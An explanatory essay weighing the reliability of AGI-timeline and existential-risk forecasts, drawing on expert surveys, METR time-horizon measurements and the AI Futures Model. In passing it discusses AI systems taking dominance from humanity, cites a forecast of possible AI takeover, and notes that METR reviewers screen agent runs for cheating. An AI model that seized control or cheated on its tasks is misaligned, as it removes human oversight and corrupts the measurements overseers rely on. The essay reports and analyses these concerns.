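# How much confidence forecasts of AGI and existential AI risk can support, and whether it is enough for a roadmap

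## What is being forecast, and what enough confidence would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does most economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters try to estimate when it will arrive, and many also estimate whether humanity would stay in charge afterwards. AGI has never arrived and humanity has never lost control to it, so nobody can calculate the odds from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Governments and investors already use these estimates, which rest on surveys, extrapolated trends, explicit models and argument.

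People often treat three separate claims as one. The first is that AGI will arrive by some date. The second is that humanity will then lose its dominance, meaning that AI systems, not humans, will decide what happens on Earth, whether or not people survive. The third is that the path to AGI can be set out in advance as a roadmap, an ordered list of milestones with or without dates. Any of these can be true while the others are false. AGI could arrive in 2030 and remain a tool. A sound argument that AGI would take over would apply whether it arrived in 2030 or 2090. A forecaster could get the year right and the order of the milestones wrong. Evidence for one claim is therefore not automatically evidence for another. For example, a chart of AI systems completing longer and longer tasks is evidence about when AGI will arrive, but provides very little about who will be in charge afterwards.

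### Rival definitions of AGI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI in current use. The one given above is close to the wording of OpenAI's charter, and it doesn't specify which tasks qualify or how many make up "most". A stricter definition requires AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of mental ability, such as reasoning and memory. On that measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and its successor GPT-5 scores 57%.

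Other definitions use criteria besides breadth of skill. Some require autonomy, the capacity to form and pursue complex goals without a person specifying the method. Others focus on whether AI can automate AI research, because AI that speeds up the development of better AI could start a feedback loop. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect, a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could satisfy the economic definition without having goals of its own, and a system that meets none of these definitions could still be dangerous if used by someone planning a cyberattack.

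Forecasters also differ on which moment they mean. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when people use it in ordinary products and workflows, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. The gaps between these stages can be long or short. Productivity across American manufacturing lagged two to four decades behind the adoption of electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

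### How the wording of a question moves the date

The wording of a question can shift forecasts by decades. In October 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

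An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could presumably fill every occupation too. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the gap to deployment, which they think full automation of labour requires. However, the organisers told respondents on both questions to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Perhaps respondents thought about adoption anyway once they had real jobs in mind. Whatever the cause, many researchers in this field do not have a settled date that a survey can collect.

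Tom Adamczewski tried to fix this in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* by combining the answers to the two questions, with equal weight, into a single estimate. By that estimate, the median expert puts a 20% chance on full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Pooling stops readers from picking the date they prefer, but it doesn't resolve the contradiction between the two sets of answers or the disagreement among experts. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

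The direction in which the forecasts are moving is better supported than the dates themselves. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which used nearly identical questions, the date for all tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for all occupations from 2164 to 2116. A further round in 2024 surveyed 1,580 researchers. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarizes their expectations in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

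The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more recent answers, from April and May 2026, and its definition of AGI sets several conditions. The system must be commercially available and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most members of the institute's panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050. The median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) also gave an 80% chance and, if it happens, expects it in 2047.

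It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", and the arithmetic is against it. The year 2050 is the midpoint only of the futures in which the panel does come to agree. Half of 80% is 40%, so the implied chance by 2050 is about 40%. Even odds come later, somewhere between 2050 and 2065, the year by which the experts put the conditional chance at 75%. (Medians of separate questions do not combine exactly, so this is approximate.)

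The panelists were also predicting what other panelists will say, which is slightly different from predicting AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute itself once missed this difference. In 2025 its staff wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated the share of panelists who would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. After a critic objected, the staff restored the question's original wording in their report and in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel.

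Other forecasts give much earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median for AGI was about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many common definitions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that the "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development down. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI researchers. The milestone concerns only one kind of work in one kind of company, so a forecast of 2027 for it does not strictly contradict a forecast of 2050 for the other milestone.

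Still, wording explains only part of the spread in forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk.

### Loss of dominance and existential risk

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It overlaps with loss of dominance, but either outcome can happen without the other. A terrorist group that used AI to design a pandemic might end humanity without any AI system ever being in charge. People might also hand their decisions over to AI systems step by step and live comfortably afterwards. They would have lost dominance, but whether that was terrible would depend on one's values.

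Surveys mostly ask about the worse outcomes in this range. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers several versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answers were 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*. About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Her reply mostly resolves that concern, but it also gives a reason to doubt the number, because people who have barely thought about a subject have little basis for an estimate of 5%.

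Forecasters also need to state whether such a figure assumes that AGI arrives. The chance of losing dominance to AGI this century is the chance that AGI arrives this century multiplied by the chance of losing dominance if it does. Someone who puts the first at 80% and the second at 10% should say 8% overall. Two people who both say 8% may disagree about both probabilities.

### Credence, calibration and scoring

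All these percentages are credences, which are degrees of belief in a claim, written as probabilities. One way to interpret a credence is as a betting price. A person with a credence of 70% should think 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim proves true. The event doesn't need to have happened before, so a credence about AGI is meaningful, though it may not be reliable.

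One test of forecasts is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred claims, about seventy will come true. But forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is well calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella that day.

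The Brier score also rewards bold forecasts when the boldness is justified. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecaster who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

The error is squared so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is q and the stated probability is p. The forecaster's expected score, calculated from that credence, is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when p equals q. Over many questions, exaggeration and excessive caution therefore both worsen the score.

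All of this requires many resolved questions, and for AGI there are none. Even one resolved question may do little to show which forecaster is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of human extinction from AI this century and another gives 20%. If the century passes safely, the first will have given that outcome 95% and the second 80%, so someone who trusted them equally at the start should now favour the first by only about 54 to 46. If extinction occurs, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Forecasters do have track records on shorter-term, more ordinary questions, such as those in tournaments, but how far those records carry over to AGI is disputed.

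### Reference classes and deep uncertainty

Without a record, forecasters usually fall back on a reference class, which is a set of past cases used to estimate the odds of a new one. For example, someone guessing how long a kitchen renovation will take can look at how long other people's took. AGI belongs to several reference classes, and they lead to different forecasts. As one more general-purpose technology, like electricity, it should take decades to change the economy, but the precedents for the arrival of a more capable competitor are much darker.

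AGI also belongs to the class of things AI researchers have predicted before. Sarma and colleagues describe a finding, from a limited set of past predictions, that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. This suggests discounting whatever date is current. Yet the Metaculus median moved from about 2070, as of 2020, to about 2033, as of early 2026. The forecast distance to AGI shrank from about fifty years to seven, whereas the earlier pattern would have kept it roughly constant. No rule determines which of these sets is the right one, and the conclusion of such an argument depends mostly on that choice.

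Deep uncertainty is part of what separates AGI from ordinary risk. In roulette or fire insurance, everyone can agree on the possible outcomes and roughly on their odds, and only luck remains. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. With AGI, people disagree about whether present methods can produce it at all, they assign very different probabilities to the outcomes, and some would consider a world run by benevolent machines a success while others would consider it a defeat. A person can still hold a credence, but there is no shared procedure for bringing other reasonable people to accept it, and more discussion does not reliably supply one. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Sarma and colleagues cite, superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months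 of structured debate.

### Usable confidence

Usable confidence is enough confidence in a claim to justify choosing one action over another, and how much is enough depends on the decision.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and an adviser can say only that its probability is between 2% and 30%. A research programme that costs 1 unit would remove a tenth of the risk. It would avert an expected loss of between 2 and 30 units, so it is worth funding anywhere in the adviser's range. A ban on the technology would remove the whole risk but cost 100 units. It would avert an expected loss of 20 units if the probability is 2% and 300 units if it is 30%, so the adviser's range is too wide to show whether the ban is worth its cost.

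Every step of this needed an estimate of how much the action would help, which a forecast does not contain. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

Confidence in a claim is separate from the case for acting on it. People who are nearly sure their house will not burn down still insure it, because the loss would be large, but the size of the loss does not make a fire more likely. Two officials may both put the chance of losing dominance at 10% and still disagree about halting development, because they differ on how damaging a halt would be, whether other countries would respect it, or how much AI could do for the sick in the meantime. In wargames held in 2024, participants' policy advice also varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they believed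 they had.

Grace's defence of the AI Impacts survey fits this way of thinking. Grace argues that the answers can be used to refute the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the 5% need not be accurate for that purpose. Policy also rests on guesses about the future, whether or not anyone writes them down, so the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of whoever is deciding. But Grace calls the figures rough estimates and thinks, reasonably, that they are more often a reason for urgent further analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

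### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents now complete software tasks that take skilled people hours, and they do a growing share of AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks their progress on software tasks with the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. In December 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at 50% success. By May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes at the much stricter rate of 80%, close to what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected for the end of the year. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80%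 of the speed-up. This estimate led Lifland and colleagues to their forecast of 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up that also covers many sceptics, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees a potential takeover by AI systems within six to twelve months.

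### Four positions

People who look at this evidence hold roughly four positions. Some, like Lifland and colleagues, build explicit models of AI progress and use them to derive dates, which they revise as new measurements come in. Others think the outcome is easier to foresee than the timing, and that humanity would lose its dominance to sufficiently capable AI whenever it arrives. A third group rejects probabilities of existential risk as a basis for public policy because it thinks nobody can justify them well enough to impose burdens on people who disagree. A fourth group, planners such as Sarma and colleagues, would prepare for a range of futures without waiting for an agreed probability, and would choose in advance which observable events should lead them to change course.

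## The case for dated forecasts built on explicit models

Building an explicit model makes the mistakes in a forecast much easier to find, even though it doesn't guarantee that the date is precise or right. When an official simply assumes that AGI is decades away, nobody can check the reasoning because it isn't written down. A written model breaks the date into parts, such as how fast AI is improving and how good it has to become. A critic can reject one part, put in another number and see how far the date moves. When new measurements come in, the forecaster can replace the part that was wrong and keep the rest.

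### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built an early model of this kind in the 2020 draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. Cotra's central guess was that the brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training would take about 10²⁴ operations if it needs as much computation as a brain performs by adulthood, and about 10⁴¹ if it needs as much as all our ancestors' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. Cotra placed other estimates between these, gave each a weight, and projected how quickly chips would get cheaper, algorithms more efficient and budgets larger. The model then forecast the year in which somebody could afford the training run, with a median of around 2050.

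Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, objected in 2021 that the brain's computation has almost no bearing on a machine's. He argued that engineers would reach AGI by a method nobody yet knew, so nobody could know how much computation it would need, and that earlier forecasts based on biology had failed. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the report was more useful for bounding the date than for pinpointing it. That is a fair defence, but the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and bounds that wide are little help to someone deciding whether to act this decade or next.

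### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters can now base their forecasts on measurements of how much useful work existing AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is the best-known such measurement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes it as the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method in four steps. METR assembles over a hundred tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success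 to task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, with the formula p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b). Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any value of b.

A second measurement determines b. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 14 hours for 50% success and one hour for 80%. An 80% chance requires (t/h)^b to equal one quarter, so with t at one hour and h at 14, b is about 0.53. The same curve gives a 26% chance of success on a 100-hour task. Because success declines so gradually with task length, choosing 80% instead of 50% as the threshold shortens the horizon by a factor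 of fourteen.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. An AI with that horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

### Extrapolating to a month and a year of work

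Horizons have grown quickly. The newsletter Understanding AI gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is a little lower than Todd's, and neither is exact. From o1 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew eighteenfold in fourteen months, doubling about every 3.4 months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's January 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months, half METR's original estimate of seven months. The main choice in any extrapolation is which of these rates to use.

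The wait is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed. That number is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the target to the current horizon. From a starting point of 16 hours in March 2026, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, or about 355 days at 105 days per doubling. A year of work (about 2,000 hours) is seven doublings away.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait for a month-long task | Wait for a year-long task |
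|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 105 days | 355 days | 2.0 years |
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 7 months | 2.0 years | 4.1 years |
| 3.1 hours, at 80% success | 105 days | 1.7 years | 2.7 years |

AI would reach a 50% success rate on year-long software tasks in spring 2028 on the fast trend and in spring 2030 on the slow trend. The bottom row uses the stricter reading for the Mythos preview, and the stricter standard delays this milestone by only about eight months.

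Errors in the starting point matter less than errors in the doubling time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, it reported an upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 that was 2.3 times its central estimate. An error of that size equals 1.2 doublings, which shifts the forecast by about four months on the fast trend, compared with two years for choosing the wrong doubling time.

### What the time horizon leaves out

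The extrapolation also starts from the weakest part of the data. By May 2026 METR was warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because its task set had too few long tasks. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. An error in those estimates would shift the newest readings, which most affect the recent slope.

METR published a new reading in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to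 design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A likely reason is the way companies train these systems. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for answers that turn out well, so it works best where a computer can check the answer at once, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear. METR designed its original tasks to be checkable, so they cover the kind of work that training improves most.

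Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar when it looked for acceleration in four measures of capability. Progress on three of them accelerated around the time developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. The fourth, based on a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no change of pace. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on that setting.

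METR lists reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over every job. Its human testers start without background knowledge, so they resemble new hires more than experienced staff. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, though it has found similar exponential trends in other fields.

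If the trends are similar, this objection only moves the forecast date back. A field in which AI's horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, or just under two years on the fast trend and just under four on the slow one. The judgement tasks are a bigger problem, because when none of a model's attempts is useful, there is no horizon yet to extrapolate from.

### How the AI Futures Model works

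Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would not be a forecast of AGI. Lifland and colleagues' group, the AI Futures Project, built its AI Futures Model to supply the steps between the two. The model has a series of milestones. A leading AI company with an automated coder would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher comes next, followed by "top-expert-dominating AI", which matches or beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and corresponds to a strict definition of AGI.

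The model uses effective compute to track progress towards the milestones. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A company that doubles its training computation and finds a method that needs a third as much computation for the same result has six times the effective compute. Researchers sometimes call such a discovery a compute multiplier.

The model assigns the automated coder a required level of effective compute and projects when a company will reach it. Along the way, AI takes over more of the coding and then more of the research, so researchers find compute multipliers faster. Effective compute then grows faster, and the next AI helps even more. This loop slows because the easiest discoveries come first, so each new one takes more work, and because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Since August, the model has also included the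 time needed to train a new AI before an improvement has any effect. This change lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff (the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it).

Setting the required level is the difficult part. The group first set it using METR's time horizon. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo expected a doubling every four months, so in a simple extrapolation this one judgement brings the date forward by about six months. By August the group had concluded that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

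Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, therefore turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolated uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

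An explicit model is useful here because anyone can vary its inputs. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. If they were right and the other two numbers are unchanged, the model predicts that the automated coder will arrive in autumn 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought those figures were too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the prediction to spring 2029. So a difference of about a factor of three in estimates of current uplift changes the predicted date by about twenty months.

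The group's full forecasts in August combined uplift, time horizons and revenue with each author's judgement. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's January 2029 and Eli Lifland's January 2030. They differed far more about how late it might arrive. Kokotajlo was 90% confident it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. They share a model and much of their evidence, so the forty-year gap comes mostly from their different beliefs about the inputs and about what the model omits.

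### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November the group gained a new input, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates how fast Anthropic's AI is improving, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and use of AI.

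The public part of the case mostly depends on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. On Anthropic's version, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses give between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR's overall estimate of a doubled pace covers only well-specified tasks.

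Whether a speed-up is temporary, lasting or growing matters as much as its size. Suppose Anthropic made two years' worth of progress in one year. If a single outsized training run supplied the extra progress, the next year should bring only one year's worth again. If the pace has doubled, the next year should bring two years' worth, and if AI is causing the speed-up, it could bring more.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well.

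Todd suggested in the spring that an unusually large increase in training computation might explain the jump, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. A company can't keep repeating an increase of that size. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw Anthropic's computing figures and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration. This is good evidence against Todd's explanation for the year as a whole, but weaker evidence about how much of the remaining speed-up will last.

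### Six methods for dating a superhuman AI researcher

Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, based on METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. (Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.) They then forecast in six ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Main assumption | Forecast |
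|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps getting better at choosing what to investigate, at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI's share of Anthropic's research work keeps rising on trend | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capability index adds a steadily larger factor of speed-up | July or December 2027 |
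| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain an accelerating loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulated futures that match the 1.7 estimate count | February 2027 |

Five of the six point to 2027. Several of the simple methods are conservative in one respect, because they extend a recent trend without including any further acceleration from AI.

The filtered model gives the earliest date, February 2027, and needs the most caution. The AI Futures Model simulates many futures, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Such futures were rare, since even the most aggressive author's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The forecast therefore comes from unusual runs of a model that its builders think went wrong somewhere. When Lifland and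 colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Saying that AI doubles the pace of progress is a much stronger claim than saying that it doubles the speed of researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the difference. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

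Growth in effective compute is the sum of growth in training computation and growth in compute multipliers. AI research speeds up only the multipliers. To double the total growth rate, the multipliers must grow three times as fast as before if they used to supply half of the growth, or two and a half times as fast if they supplied two thirds. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.

Finding multipliers takes both researchers and chips for experiments. Cotra assumes that output is the square root of the product of the two. If the supply of chips stays on its usual trend, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so Cotra ends up with a labour uplift of very roughly 10. That means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which achieves more than having ten times as many researchers, because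 people in large teams get in each other's way.

Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of about 12 in informal polls, and Cotra finds the match surprisingly good. The match provides only limited support, though, because informal polls are weak evidence.

### Self-reported productivity

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's experiment of early 2025, AI tools made experienced programmers 20% slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*), and Todd notes that software engineers greatly overestimated the benefit. METR began a second experiment that August, but many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least, so we can learn little from the result about today's tools.

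Surveys inside AI companies also have problems. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Lifland and colleagues have a partial answer to this. In Anthropic's surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same factor, the exaggeration does not affect the calculated growth rate. The raw figures imply that the extra speed doubled every two months, which Lifland and colleagues lengthened to three and a half because Mythos was ahead of trend. But the bias may change over time, because programmers who no longer work without AI have less and less to compare it with.

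Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, tests the claim by asking what would follow from it. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of the chips it uses for experiments, before giving up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to that. OpenAI asked its own staff a similar question, and the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its computing power to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, this implies that AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

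This is a strong objection, although 1.3 is too low an estimate of AI's total contribution. The question leaves out whatever researchers gained from GPT-5.2, which was already a useful assistant. The answers also concern OpenAI, not Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be only slightly higher than 1.3.

Controlled experiments would be better than either survey. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That is a large gain between models released only months apart, and it doesn't rely on participants' estimates of their own productivity. But the pilot covered a single task with an easily measured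 goal, so it can't show how much AI speeds up a researcher's whole week.

### Chips for experiments

Tadepalli also points out a gap in the reasoning from METR's report, which excluded faster growth in training computation as the main cause of the speed-up, but not faster growth in the computation that Anthropic gives its researchers for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computation would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has probably done something like this, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips.

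If so, Cotra's calculation overstates the contribution needed from labour, since it assumes that chips for experiments stayed on trend. The two causes are hard to separate because, on Tadepalli's account, the company adds chips in response to AI's help. But the difference matters for the forecast because AI systems can multiply researchers' labour much faster than anyone can build data centres, so a speed-up that relies on extra chips is more likely to level off.

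### How independent the methods are

The six methods share sources and assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues describe the research taste method as a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, and they filtered the full model with METR's estimate. The labour method and one version of the index method both depend on self-reported uplift. The automation levels also come from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, or its staff are too optimistic, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

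The agreement the group found in August was more reassuring because one of the three methods used revenue. Customers have to pay real money, and Todd considers revenue the hardest measure to game. But revenue also has a weakness, because some of Anthropic's growth came from taking a larger share of the market, which can't continue indefinitely. Its revenue had been growing tenfold a year, while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold.

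Evidence from other companies would help more. Tadepalli observes that Google DeepMind has recently caught up with its rivals in public models, although its published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. If AI-assisted research were already deciding the race, we would expect the company doing the most of it to be pulling ahead. Tadepalli acknowledges that the gap between the companies' unreleased models may be larger than the gap between their public ones.

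### From automated research to AGI

Even if the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it may not be AGI as most people define it, which has to do much besides AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect the remaining steps to be quick, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

People with longer timelines usually dispute this link between automated AI research and rapid progress to general ability. A superhuman researcher can design a better way of learning, but to master law or management an AI may also need data from those fields, and some of that data accumulates only as fast as court cases and business decisions play out. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but is not sure of it, and makes the narrower point that METR's report, which measured progress on well-specified tasks, has no bearing on whether it exists. A reader who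 doubted the link in October has no new reason to change that view.

With an explicit model, forecasters can at least see where they disagree. The AI Futures Project and its critics can accept the same date for the superhuman AI researcher, differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, and still identify the step that accounts for the difference.

### A trend that broke

All these forecasts assume that some trend will continue, or change in a way the forecaster has anticipated. In November OpenAI published data showing a sharp break in a trend in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code.

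Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws would have suggested the opposite. Under these laws, loss falls by a fixed proportion each time computation grows tenfold, so if computation grows at a steady rate, each year's improvement should be a little smaller than the last.

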